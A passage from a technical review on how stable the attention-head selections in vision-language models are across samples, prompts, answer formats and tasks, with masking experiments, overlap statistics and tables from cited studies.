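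Some of the disagreement is real, however. RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg contain other phrases for photos from the same COCO collection, and their lists for this model share 19 and 20 heads with the RefCOCO list. Toloka, a crowd-sourced benchmark with other images, shares 15 heads with RefCOCO but 18 with RefSpatialBench. Four of the five heads that are on the RefSpatialBench list but not the RefCOCO list (layer 16, heads 4 and 16; layer 19, head 25; layer 20, head 21) are also on the Toloka list, which is unlikely to be chance. The model seems to use a common core of heads on all five benchmarks, plus a few that depend on the kind of image or phrase. In the other three models, the RefCOCO and RefSpatialBench lists agree somewhat better, with 16 to 18 shared heads.

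There is also a stricter chance level. Both lists draw only on layers 14 to 20, and within those layers they favour 16 and 19. Suppose a random list had to take as many heads from each layer as the real one does. With $a_l$ and $b_l$ as the number of heads that the two lists take from layer $l$, and 28 heads per layer, the expected overlap is

$$\sum_l \frac{a_l\,b_l}{28}=3.75$$

Fifteen is still about four times the overlap expected from two lists that agree only on the layers. But those lists would share about four heads, and the plain hypergeometric test would give an overlap of four or more a probability of roughly one in a thousand. A claim that *particular heads* recur, and not just particular layers, should therefore rest on the layer-matched figure.

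The consequences of a 75% overlap depend on how an engineer edits the heads. Weakening or masking the 20 RefCOCO heads will affect all of the 12 strongest heads for spatial phrases. Amplifying them will also amplify five heads that rank lower on those phrases, with unknown side effects.

### Rank correlation

Rank correlation avoids the cut-off by comparing the positions of all heads in the two rankings. Spearman's version is

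$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_h d_h^2}{M(M^2-1)}$$

where $d_h$ is the difference between head $h$'s ranks. It weighs every head equally, and most heads do next to nothing for the function in question. In the four models that Park, Choi and colleagues studied most closely, fewer than 15% of heads put more than a thousandth of their attention on the target region.

The correlation $\rho$ depends mostly on heads that nobody intends to edit. If a change of prompt swapped the top 20 heads of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the heads at ranks 21 to 40, the two top-20 lists would share no head, yet $\rho$ would be 0.9998. If the top 20 instead kept their ranks and the other 764 heads were shuffled at random, the lists would be identical, but $\rho$ would be about 0.07.

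The remedy is to leave out inactive heads. When Kang and colleagues checked whether highly ranked localization heads also outline objects better, they counted only heads that their procedure had selected for at least 1% of the samples. In the worked example, the rank correlation among the 15 shared heads is 0.70, and the order changes noticeably. On the spatial phrases, layer 18, head 16 drops from third to tenth, and layer 19, head 19 climbs from 17th to ninth.

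### Split-half correlation and the noise ceiling

Split-half correlation measures how much a ranking depends on the sample. The researcher randomly divides the samples into two halves, computes every head's average score in each half, and correlates the two sets of scores. If the correlation uses the scores themselves (Pearson's version) instead of their ranks, the problem is the reverse of the one above, because a single strong head can make the correlation high. For example, if one head scores 0.05 in both halves and the other 783 scores are noise, unrelated between the halves, with a standard deviation of 0.001, the correlation is still about 0.76.

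It is often more informative to count how many of the top k heads the two halves share. This gives a noise ceiling, the overlap to expect when only the sample changes. Kadir and Sonntag computed it with 400 image strips per dataset and 200 random splits, and the halves shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. The median overlap was 84 when they switched between comics and COCO photos, 55 when they changed the type of question, and 49 when they changed the tokens from which they measured attention. They also divided each overlap by its ceiling. For one pair of settings, 83.8 shared heads and a ceiling of 97.8 gave a ratio of 0.86.

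The ceiling matters most for selection rules that measure effects, which are noisier. In the study of false premises by Jiang and colleagues, the halves shared only 79.6% of the driving heads. An 80% overlap between prompts would therefore be no evidence of change in that study, but it would be a clear shift under Kadir and Sonntag's attention rule.

High overlap between the heads selected from two halves of the data doesn't show that those heads matter. When Kadir and Sonntag scored attention from the last token of a prompt such as "What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?", the two halves shared about 98 of the top 100 heads, and comics and COCO photos shared 81. But masking either set's attention to the image hardly changed the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about photos.

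### Distance between score distributions

Another way to compare two rankings is to plot a histogram of the head scores under each condition and measure the distance between the histograms, for example the largest gap between their cumulative curves (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). This can show whether a function is equally concentrated in two models, but not whether the same heads perform it, because a histogram doesn't record which head has which score. If three heads score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in one condition and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in the other, the histograms are identical even though the best and worst heads have swapped places.

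The distance can also be large when nothing relevant has changed. Scores that add up attention inside a box tend to be lower when the boxes are smaller, so a dataset of small objects might halve every score without changing the ranking. A small distance can occur with any amount of overlap between the two sets. Distance is therefore the least useful of the measures for someone with a list of heads to edit.

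### Masking the borrowed set

All of these measures compare scores or positions. The direct test of a borrowed list is to mask it in the new setting and compare the damage with that from the list found there. If $a$ stands for the accuracy that remains after masking, a simple index of transfer is

$$T=\frac{a_{\text{random}}-a_{\text{borrowed}}}{a_{\text{random}}-a_{\text{own}}}$$

A $T$ of 1 means that masking the borrowed heads does as much damage as masking the setting's own, and 0 means that it does no more than masking random heads. Park, Choi and colleagues tested this within one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by selecting 20 heads from a single random token of the written answer, whereas their standard rule uses all of the answer's tokens. Accuracy on RefCOCO was 7.2% with the one-token list masked, 7.5% with the standard list masked, and 86.0% with random heads masked, so $T$ is 1.00. They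 also ran this kind of test, which they call cross-masking, between models that share a language backbone.

But $T$ saturates. Masking only the top ten heads of this model leaves 9.7%, so any list of 20 that includes those ten will probably reach a $T$ of about 0.97, whatever its other ten heads are. Equal damage at k = 20 therefore doesn't show that two lists are equivalent. It's better to compare them at several sizes, including one where the model's own list does only part of the damage. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on RefCOCO, that size is between five and ten heads.

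Masking two overlapping lists of heads will also do similar damage simply because of the heads they share, so the shared and unshared heads should be masked separately. Kadir and Sonntag did this for six pairs of lists. In the three pairs that measured attention from the words of the question, masking the shared heads had a small but measurable effect, and masking the heads found on only one list had no measurable effect. But the unshared groups were smaller, and masking random subsets of the shared heads of the same size had no detectable effect either. The comparison therefore can't show whether the unshared heads are unimportant or the groups were too small. Park, Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by masking equal numbers of heads, from 5 to 30, from the shared group and from each unshared group.

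The random control needs more than one draw. Kadir and Sonntag compared each list with many random lists that took the same number of heads from each layer, and computed

$$p=\frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

where $R$ is the number of random lists and $b$ the number that did at least as well as the real one. With 20 random lists, $p$ can't fall below 0.048, and with 250 it can reach 0.004. How much this matters depends on the intervention. When they masked attention to the image, the random lists all scored close to zero, so one draw would have been a tolerable control. When they forced heads to attend to a chosen part of the image, scores for single random lists ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, and none of the 12 selected lists did significantly better than its random counterparts. A fix that redirects attention needs many random lists, or its effect may have little to do with the heads it targets.

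### A new sample of the same data

Before testing a new prompt or model, it makes sense to test a new sample of the same data. If the list of heads changes between samples, differences between prompts or models will be hard to interpret.

Attention rules pass this test well. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the only model they tested, Park, Choi and colleagues recovered nearly the same heads from 5 to 10 labelled images as from 200, and masking those heads did similar damage. The masking comparison, however, is affected by the saturation described above. Kang and colleagues repeated their selection five times and reported the mean and standard deviation of how often each head was chosen. The same three heads ranked highest when they changed the attention threshold or varied the number of heads noted per image from 1 to 14.

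Circuits in text models are much less stable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 new datasets from each original one by sampling with replacement and repeated the whole circuit search on each. The Jaccard index between the resulting circuits averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. This may be partly because some circuits had fewer than ten connections, so replacing one changes the index a lot. Méloux et al. also traced the instability to the effect scores, which vary widely from one input to the next, and to the cut-off, which turns small differences in score into different circuits. Both problems also apply to heads that researchers select by effect.

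Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean Jaccard index of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two lists of 20 heads would need to share 18 to reach it, and two lists of 100 would need to share 89. Kadir and Sonntag's attention lists pass easily. The threshold applies to resampling, so the RefCOCO and RefSpatialBench lists should not be judged unstable for their 0.60, which comes from a change of dataset.

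*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that, in vision transformers, agreement between repeated searches rose steadily with the number of images. Searches that select different heads can still find the same function. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five text models for a simple copying task, using words of different frequency. The circuits differed, even between repeated runs on words of the same frequency, but connections found with one group of words also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Low overlap between samples is therefore a reason to collect more data or to keep only the heads that recur in most resamples, but it does not by itself prove that the model works differently on different inputs.

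### How many samples, and which splits

A careful test uses three non-overlapping sets of images, two for selecting heads and one for masking or editing them. The data has to be divided by image. RefCOCO has 142,210 phrases for 19,994 images, about seven per image, so a random division of phrases will put the same photo in more than one set and make the lists of selected heads look more stable than they are.

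For an attention rule with labelled boxes, 200 images in each selection set should be plenty. Rules that measure effects need more images, about 500 for the one Yang and colleagues used. When comparing two datasets or two prompts, both lists of heads should come from equally large samples. Otherwise, the overlap will reflect a difference in noise as well as the change of interest.

Resampling takes little compute because the researcher can store each head's score on each image, then recompute the ranking for hundreds of random splits without running the model again. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) draws four samples of 1,000 from a pool of about 10,000 and compares them in pairs. This simpler design also works when the whole search has to be repeated.

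The size of the third set depends on the size of the effect one hopes to detect. Park, Choi and colleagues tested four models on the 8,611 RefCOCO phrases left over after selection, and seven more on 500. At an accuracy of 86%, 500 examples give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough when masking removes 70 points or more. On RefSpatialBench, which has 100 examples, the standard error is about five points, and masking 20 random heads lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 43% to 36%. Testing a hallucination fix that gains one or two points on yes/no questions takes about 5,000 questions, which brings the standard error down to half a point. Fewer are needed if the same questions are scored with and without the fix, because the two runs will agree on most answers.

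## Changing the prompt and the answer format

Teams change prompts more often than they change models, for example by rewording a question, adding a hint or asking for the answer in another form. Rewording seems to leave the same heads important, at least for short factual questions. Changing the answer format can reorder the heads' importance ranking almost completely, although part of that effect probably comes from how researchers score the heads.

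### Rewording the question

The most direct test of paraphrases comes from Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to name the main object in a photo and estimated how much each head contributed to the answer. Masking one head at a time revealed little, so they cut a random 75% of the heads off from the image, repeated this 10,000 times per photo, and fitted a linear model to the results:

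$$\hat\pi(x)=b+\sum_h x_h\,\theta_h$$

$x_h$ is 1 if head $h$ can read the image and 0 if it can't. $\hat\pi$ is the predicted score of the answer word, scaled so that the intact model gets 1 and a model with every head cut off from the image gets 0. The fitted $\theta_h$ is head $h$'s contribution.

They then had ChatGPT write nine other versions of the question, such as "In one word, what is the primary focus of the photo?", and compared the contributions under each version with the original ones. The cosine similarity (1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones) ranged from 0.91 to 0.97, with an average of 0.95. Cosine similarity depends mostly on large values, so the strongest heads must have kept roughly the same importance. The test used only 40 samples per prompt, and they don't report the similarity between two samples under the same prompt, so some of the small difference may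 be noise. All ten prompts asked for a single word, so the test doesn't cover other answer formats.

The content of the photo affected the heads' contributions more than the wording of the prompt did. Photos of the same or related objects produced similar contributions. Heads selected on pictures of food may therefore be a poor choice for pictures of vehicles, even if the prompt stays the same.

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, tested paraphrases at a coarser level, using groups of tokens instead of heads. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on two images with the same question, copied the hidden states of the question's words from the second run into the first, and checked which image the answer matched. For questions about where one object is in relation to another, 87% to 94% of the answers on natural images matched the second image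 with each of four wordings. No rewording changed the main route by which image information reached the answer.

Results on the models' answers are less reassuring. *PARC* (2025) compares 22 vision-language models and finds that they tolerate simple rewordings, such as an instruction in place of a question, better than changes that alter the expected answer. But wordier versions of the prompt were among the most disruptive text changes. The head-level tests used short prompts, so their results may not hold for long ones.

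None of these studies varied the system prompt (the general instructions that come before the user's question) or the chat template (the fixed text that marks whose turn it is). Changing the template could matter a lot because it would replace the label that opens the assistant's turn and the colon after it. Kim and colleagues found that image information enters the text mainly at these tokens. With only the most important heads active, letting only these tokens read the image preserved about 98% of the answer's score in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

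### Drawing a box or naming the object

Some prompt changes add information. Bi and colleagues compared six versions of the PointQA counting questions. The question asked about objects in general ("How many objects are there?"), named the object ("How many people are in the picture?") or named a broad category ("How many beings are there?"). They asked each type with and without a box drawn around the relevant region of the image.

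The box barely changed which heads attended to the image and did not make them attend more to the region inside it. Naming the object had a clearer effect, because some heads that were inactive for the general question now attended to the image, including layer 30, head 12 (counting from 0). Naming broad categories such as "beings" changed little. Perhaps a head needs a word it can match with something specific in the picture, but the experiment did not test this.

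Bi and colleagues compared attention heat maps and gave no overlap figures for the six versions, so the number of additional heads is unclear. These heads may not affect the answer, since layer 30 is near the end of the model and masking the top heads in the last third of the layers hurt performance on POPE far less than masking those in the first third. An engineer who adds a box to the image can probably keep the same candidate heads, but it is worth ranking the heads again if the new prompt names objects and the old one did not. Kadir and Sonntag's results are consistent with this, since a new type of question changed their lists of heads far more than new images did.

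### From yes/no to multiple choice

Qian and colleagues compared answer formats by turning POPE's yes/no questions into multiple-choice questions about the same images. The new questions ask which of four objects, labelled A to D, appears in the image, or which does not. They ranked the text-to-text heads for each dataset and correlated the rankings. The table compares each dataset with the adversarial yes/no questions on COCO images.

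| Second dataset | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen-VL-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, COCO, absent objects chosen at random | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Yes/no, images from another collection (GQA) | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Multiple choice, COCO | 0.12 | 0.05 |

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, new images made no difference to the agreement between head rankings as long as the answers were yes or no. Changing the answer format on the same images removed almost all of the agreement, leaving a correlation of 0.12, which means that one ranking explains about 1.5% of the variation in the other. In Qwen-VL-Chat, new images weakened the agreement somewhat, and the correlation between yes/no questions and captions was −0.01. For the newer Qwen2.5-VL, Qian and colleagues tested only their fix, on POPE with the 7B and 72B versions, so there is no evidence on whether its rankings change with the format.

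Resampling alone is unlikely to explain such a drop. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), which studies conflicts between an image and the model's prior knowledge, head selections from different folds of the data differed by at most three heads.

The correlations still need careful reading, because the text-to-text score (a head's boost to the correct answer's first token, minus its boost to the wrong ones) depends heavily on the word the model has to produce. Suppose a head raises "Yes" by 0.5 and lowers "No" by 0.5, whatever the image shows. It scores +1 when the object is present and −1 when it is absent, so it averages 0 over POPE's balanced questions. A head therefore gets a high average score only if it promotes "Yes" when the object is present and "No" when it is absent.

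On a multiple-choice question, the same head would have to promote the letter of the correct option instead of "Yes" or "No", so the ranking of heads could change even if the same heads found the object. Qian and colleagues link these heads to following the answer format. On that reading, some of the "hallucination heads" identified with yes/no questions are heads that write "Yes" or "No" at the wrong time.

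The multiple-choice questions are also harder, because the model has to check four objects instead of one and some questions ask for the absent object. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 64.4% of the adversarial multiple-choice questions right, compared with 80.9% for yes/no. A cleaner experiment would keep the question "Is there a chair in the image?" and ask the model to reply "A" for yes and "B" for no. If the ranking changed just as much, changing the answer token would be enough to explain the result.

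Answer format also affects which heads attention-based rules select. *MaskCD* (2025) selects image heads by a threshold on attention, once while the model writes captions and once while it answers yes/no questions. The yes/no answers yielded very few image heads. Colour words yielded the most, nouns fewer, and words such as "yes", "no" and "the" far fewer still. Changing the type of image had much less effect, and the selected heads overlapped strongly. Anyone who selects heads at the answer token should therefore use replies that name or describe things, unless the product gives yes/no answers.

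Heads selected on one dataset can also be useful on other data in the same format. Qian and colleagues selected heads on POPE and reused them on yes/no questions about number, position and colour, where their fix still raised the scores.

### Two routes from the image to the reply

One possible explanation for why a "yes" needs so few image heads is that the model does most of its reading of the image before it answers. Qian and colleagues tested this with attention knockouts, which block one group of tokens from attending to another. They blocked attention to the image from the reply tokens in one test and from the prompt tokens in the other.

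| Model and measure | No knockout | Reply blocked from image | Prompt blocked from image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, POPE accuracy (random split) | 85.1 | 83.2 | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, captions with an invented object | 52.2 | 62.4 | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, invented share of mentioned objects | 14.6 | 32.4 | – |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, POPE accuracy (random split) | 84.5 | 83.4 | 49.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, captions with an invented object | 43.4 | 78.4 | – |
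| Qwen-VL-Chat, invented share of mentioned objects | 13.5 | 48.0 | – |

Blocking the reply's access to the image hardly affected yes/no answers, but it more than doubled the share of invented objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions. Blocking the prompt's access reduced yes/no accuracy to chance. Qian and colleagues conclude that yes/no questions use the indirect route through the question's words, while captions also need the direct one. This makes sense because a caption introduces objects that the prompt never named, and the model has to get them from the image as it writes. Still, about two thirds of the objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions were real when the reply had no access to the image, so the prompt's tokens must carry a rough summary of the scene.

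The yes/no results may reflect how the knockouts were designed. A model predicts the first word of its reply from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. If the knockouts counted that token as part of the prompt, it could still read the image when the reply was blocked, but not when the prompt was blocked. Both results would then appear whichever route the model normally uses.

Salazar and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the last token as a separate group. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, blocking that token from the image changed accuracy by −5.5 to +4.4 points on ten datasets. Blocking the question's words instead lowered the recognition of simple shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. These were not yes/no questions, but the results support the indirect route for this model. But Kim and colleagues found that the question's words received hardly any of the image information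 that LLaVA-1.5-7B needed to name an object in a photo. The two experiments used different pictures and different ways of cutting off the image, so it remains unclear how much this model depends on the question's words.

Qian and colleagues tested whether the two routes use the same heads by naming some objects in the prompt and asking for a caption about others. They ranked heads by how well each attended to the right region, once at the objects in the prompt and once at those in the reply. The two rankings were largely uncorrelated in both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, although the top ten heads in each ranking attended to the image more than the average head did. A fix that strengthens the heads used for the reply may therefore miss the ones that matter for a yes/no question.

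### Listing the possible answers

The wording of the prompt can also change the route. Salazar and colleagues compared two versions of a question about an object's shape. One ended with "Answer with a single word", and the other listed the permitted answers (circle, square, star and triangle). In both versions, the correct reply was the same word and Qwen3-VL-4B got every question right.

To see where the answer came from, they again copied running states from a run on a second image, one layer at a time. They measured the effect with a restoration score:

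$$R=\frac{P_{\text{copied}}(\tilde y)-P_1(\tilde y)}{P_2(\tilde y)-P_1(\tilde y)}$$

Here $\tilde y$ is the right answer for the second image, $P_1$ and $P_2$ are its probabilities in normal runs on the first and second image, and $P_{\text{copied}}$ is its probability in the first run after the copying. If "square" has a probability of 0.02 for the first image and 0.92 for the second, and copying raises the 0.02 to 0.47, then $R$ is 0.5.

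Without the list of options, copying the question's words had no effect at any layer, so the last token must have read the shape directly from the image. With the list, copying the words had a substantial effect across several middle layers. The answer token was the same in both versions, so it can't be the cause. The listed options probably gave the model words to match against the image. Listing the options did not change the main route for questions about an object's position or about spatial relations.

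If the two routes use different heads, as Qian and colleagues found, adding a list of options to a prompt could change which heads matter. Salazar and colleagues did not examine individual heads, so this has not been established and is worth testing again.

Their work also limits what a knockout can show. Qwen3-VL-4B normally recognises objects by the direct route, yet blocking that route raised its accuracy on photos by 1.4 points. When they replaced the photo with noise but kept the question's states from a normal run, the model still named 82% of the objects. Evidently the question's words hold a second copy of the information, which the model uses when the direct route is blocked. A small drop after a knockout, as on POPE, therefore shows that the model can manage without a route, but it may still use that route normally. Likewise, masking a group of heads that serves one route may look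 harmless only because the other route takes over.

### Prompts that contain a false claim

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses counting to study prompts that contain a false fact. It takes images whose objects a model has counted correctly, then asks the model to describe one to five more objects than the image contains. The models usually gave the true number when there were two to four objects, but above four they increasingly repeated the false number, in up to 80–90% of replies.

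To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average over all token positions and counted how often this switched the reply from the false number to the true one. They then masked the best heads together, choosing how many to mask separately for each model.

| | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Janus-Pro-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads masked | 10 | 3 | 10 |
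| Repeats the false number, no masking (%) | 42.6 | 56.5 | 64.1 |
| Same, random heads from the same layers masked (%) | 37.8 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| Same, selected heads masked (%) | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| Gives the true number, no masking (%) | 45.7 | 37.7 | 30.5 |
| Same, selected heads masked (%) | 77.8 | 70.7 | 70.9 |

Masking the heads selected on counting also made the models less likely to repeat a wrong object colour given in the prompt. The share of replies that did so fell from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. This is good evidence that the heads copy false claims in general, although both tasks used prompts of the same form ("Describe the …").

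Masking these heads nearly eliminates hallucinations copied from a false claim in the prompt, but it changed accuracy by at most one point on POPE, whose questions contain no such claim. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses fine-tuning to target errors induced by the prompt, and reports equal or better results on other hallucination benchmarks.

In Qwen2-VL, masking the top three heads corrected 67% of the replies, but masking the top ten corrected only 3%, apparently because it interfered with text generation. Masking ten heads works in the other two models, but it would be a bad default for Qwen2-VL.

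Masking also changed the form of the replies. The numbers in the prompts were digits, and before masking, Janus-Pro used a digit in 44% of its replies. After masking, it used a digit in 3% and wrote the number as a word in the rest. The share of replies with a digit fell from 28% to 5% in Qwen2-VL and from 8% to less than 1% in LLaVA-OneVision. Software that looks for a digit would miss correct answers written as words, so a test of such a fix should run the product's own answer parser and count the replies it can't read.

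## Changing the task

A new task usually changes the wording, the answer format and the information the model needs from the image at the same time. Models still depend on many of the same heads. But an attention pattern that accompanies errors in one task can accompany correct answers in another, so a fix based on attention patterns is less likely to carry over to a new task than a list of important heads.

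### Box-finding heads on seven other benchmarks

Park, Choi and colleagues provide the best evidence for a shared mechanism. They masked the 20 visual retrieval heads that they had found with RefCOCO's bounding boxes, then ran the same models on seven question-answering benchmarks. The table gives accuracy before and after masking, in percent.

| Benchmark (number of questions) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
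|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAW, object attributes (6,309) | 63.8 → 40.5 | 74.8 → 51.0 | 73.1 → 47.6 | 72.6 → 54.4 |
| Spatial457, single objects (670) | 68.2 → 36.0 | 78.2 → 36.9 | 73.1 → 37.3 | 66.3 → 39.3 |
| SpatialRGPT, object size (266) | 36.1 → 21.8 | 50.8 → 22.9 | 50.0 → 38.0 | 50.4 → 41.0 |
| CV-Bench, spatial reasoning (2,638) | 75.1 → 53.3 | 87.6 → 68.7 | 85.9 → 69.3 | 80.3 → 68.6 |
| MMStar, vision-centred questions (1,500) | 58.3 → 47.9 | 63.0 → 47.7 | 67.9 → 47.6 | 64.9 → 51.5 |
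| CountBenchQA, counting (491) | 83.9 → 61.5 | 88.4 → 74.5 | 81.3 → 60.1 | 78.0 → 65.2 |
| MathVista, visual maths (1,000) | 71.5 → 61.7 | 66.5 → 43.0 | 80.0 → 65.7 | 78.9 → 66.3 |

Accuracy fell in all 28 cases, by 9.4 to 41.3 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 23.3 points on attributes, 22.4 on counting and 9.8 on visual maths. Masking 20 random heads in that model changed these scores by at most half a point. Across all models and benchmarks, random masking changed accuracy by −4.6 to +3.4 points. Both extremes come from SpatialRGPT, which has 266 questions and therefore a standard error of about three points.

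The heads came from a task in which the model writes coordinates, but they also matter when it answers multiple-choice questions. Park and colleagues tested them on VAW, which they converted to multiple choice, and on the multiple-choice part of MathVista. These heads stay important across answer formats, unlike those that Qian and colleagues ranked by their effect on the answer token.

Accuracy drops much less on these benchmarks than on box prediction. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost about 90% of its accuracy on RefCOCO, but 37% on VAW and 14% on MathVista. Guessing probably explains part of the gap, because a random option is often right, while a random box almost never is. On Spatial457, all four models fell from between 66% and 78% to between 36% and 39%. On MMStar, three of the four ended within 0.3 points of one another. These may be the scores a model gets when it can't find the object and answers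 from the question alone. Running the benchmarks without images would test this.

InternVL3.5-8B had the smallest drop on five of the seven benchmarks. It also kept the most accuracy on RefCOCO with 20 heads masked (32%), so a list of 20 probably covers less of the mechanism in this model than in the others.

Park and colleagues did not rank heads separately for counting or attributes. Their result shows that these models need at least some of the box heads to count, but other heads may matter more. They also masked the heads as a group, so five of them could account for a 20-point drop. The transfer index $T$ would settle whether other heads matter more for counting, but it requires a list of heads selected on that task.

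### Fluent answers about the wrong place

On the box task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still wrote valid boxes with its visual retrieval heads masked, but it put them in the wrong places. This is evidence against the possibility that masking lowers scores on every task simply by breaking the model's ability to write a reply.

Park and colleagues' examples from question answering show the same kind of failure. An intact model correctly said that a utility bike was purple, but with the heads masked it replied that the bike was not clearly visible. Asked about the colour of a banner, the masked model wrote that it could not read the banner's text, then answered "brown" instead of "blue". It also denied that a picture contained a purple jet. The replies are grammatical and on topic, so a user would take them for ordinary mistakes.

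This is good evidence that the heads are not needed for writing in general. It is weaker evidence that they are specialised for vision, because every benchmark in the comparison uses images. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* identified heads in Qwen3-VL-8B whose removal destroyed retrieval from both text and images. Masking the 20 box heads on a text-only lookup task would show whether some of them are also needed for text retrieval. Until someone runs that test, an engineer who edits these heads should also check the model's performance on long text documents.

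### False claims about objects, attributes and relations

Hallucination-driving heads also keep some of their effect when the type of error changes. Jiang and colleagues selected these heads on object conflicts, where the question assumes an object that isn't in the image. They then zeroed them on questions with a false attribute or relation, and on another benchmark, SCI, whose questions replace an object in the image with a different one. The table gives the percentage of replies that followed the false claim before and after zeroing.

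| Model (heads zeroed) | Object | Attribute | Relation | SCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (30) | 28.8 → 22.5 | 55.4 → 48.4 | 56.9 → 47.4 | 64.0 → 48.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (30) | 30.5 → 25.9 | 55.7 → 44.3 | 58.8 → 55.5 | 44.6 → 39.1 |
| InternVL3-8B (47) | 69.0 → 42.9 | 84.9 → 59.1 | 80.3 → 62.3 | 94.0 → 75.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B (50) | 44.4 → 22.4 | 65.4 → 33.0 | 67.7 → 47.7 | 94.8 → 76.1 |
| LLaVA-7B (64) | 86.4 → 66.1 | 94.3 → 77.4 | 92.5 → 79.5 | 99.2 → 95.0 |

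The rate fell in every case, by between 3.2 points (Qwen3-VL-8B on relations) and 32.4 points (LLaVA-NeXT-7B on attributes). Zeroing the heads halved LLaVA-NeXT's error rate on objects and attributes but cut it by only a fifth on SCI. LLaVA-7B still followed the false claim in 95% of its SCI replies. The two Qwen models showed some of the smallest effects, but Jiang and colleagues tuned the number of heads separately for each model and zeroed fewer in the Qwen models. The table therefore can't show whether those models depend less on such heads.

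It also lacks a random-head control for the new conflict types and a comparison set of heads selected on attributes or relations. The result still makes it unlikely that the heads respond only to missing objects. But all four tests put a false claim in the prompt, so they don't show that the heads drive hallucination in general. For example, the heads that copy false counts hardly affected results on POPE.

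The driving heads also help the models answer ordinary questions, which contain no false claim. Jiang and colleagues' fix, MACI, zeroes these heads only when a small classifier detects a conflict between the question and the image. Accuracy on ordinary questions still fell from 63.4% to 56.9% in LLaVA-7B and from 73.5% to 68.8% in InternVL3-8B, and by less than two points in the other three models.

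The classifier transferred less well than the heads did. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen conflicting question higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one (0.5 is chance). After training on object conflicts, the classifier's AUROC was 0.89 to 0.95 on new object conflicts and 0.77 to 0.89 on attribute conflicts. On SCI, MACI lowered the error rate by 7.9 points on average, while always zeroing the heads lowered it by 12.4 points. MACI's reduction was probably smaller because the classifier missed some conflicts.

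### Locating an object and recognising it

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, ranked heads separately for two tasks in LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-8B. In one task the model gave a bounding box for an object, and in the other it answered a yes/no question about whether the object was present.

They used 50 photos, each in two versions, the original and a copy from which an image-editing model had removed the object. They ran the model on the edited copy but replaced one head's output with its output from the original photo. Then they measured how much of the lost performance came back:

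$$\text{MF}_h=\frac{P_{\text{edited}}-P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{edited}}-P_{\text{original}}}$$

$P$ is perplexity, which is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. If perplexity is 9 on the edited copy, 1.5 on the original and 6 after the replacement, the head scores 0.4. A score near 1 means the head alone restores almost all of the performance.

The two tasks shared two of their top ten heads in the LLaVA models and one in InternVL3.5-8B. Of the top 50, they shared 20 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 15 in LLaVA-1.5-13B and 18 in InternVL3.5-8B. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the tasks rely on largely distinct heads.

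Two random lists of 50 heads would share about two, so the overlap is eight to ten times the chance level. But in LLaVA-1.5-7B, most of the active heads for both tasks are in the same six layers, which contain 192 heads. Two random lists of 50 from those layers would share 13. An overlap of 20 is modestly higher, so much of it may come from shared layers.

Some of the *disagreement* may not be real either. The lists come from only 50 photos, and rules that measure effects are noisy even with larger samples. The answer format also changed with the task, from coordinates to yes or no, and a change of format is enough to reorder some rankings. Having the model answer both tasks with an option letter would separate the effect of the task from that of the format.

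Schaumlöffel and colleagues provide independent evidence that the tasks need different information. They shuffled the image tokens before they reached the language backbone. LLaVA-1.5-7B's localization score fell from 35.3% to 1.9%, but its score for listing the objects in the picture rose from 58.1% to 62.4%. InternVL3.5-8B fell from 72.6% to 4.7% on localization and from 83.3% to 81.2% on listing. A model can recognise a dog without knowing which tokens are next to each other, but it needs that information to draw a box around the dog.

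Separate heads can still depend on one another. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues zeroed the heads that mattered most for recognition, localization accuracy fell sharply, even though few of those heads were on the localization list. Zeroing the same number of unimportant heads had little effect. They infer that the model first identifies the object and then works out its extent. They tested how zeroing the heads on each list affected localization, but not recognition, so we don't know whether recognition also depends on the localization heads.

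If it does not, their result still fits with that of Park and colleagues. Most visual questions are about a particular thing. To report the colour of the utility bike, for example, the model first has to find the bike. It may not need that step to tell whether the picture contains a bike. On this reading, the box heads matter for tasks that refer to a specific object in the image, and they should transfer less well to tasks that only involve identifying the kind of scene.

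### Four tasks on the same photographs

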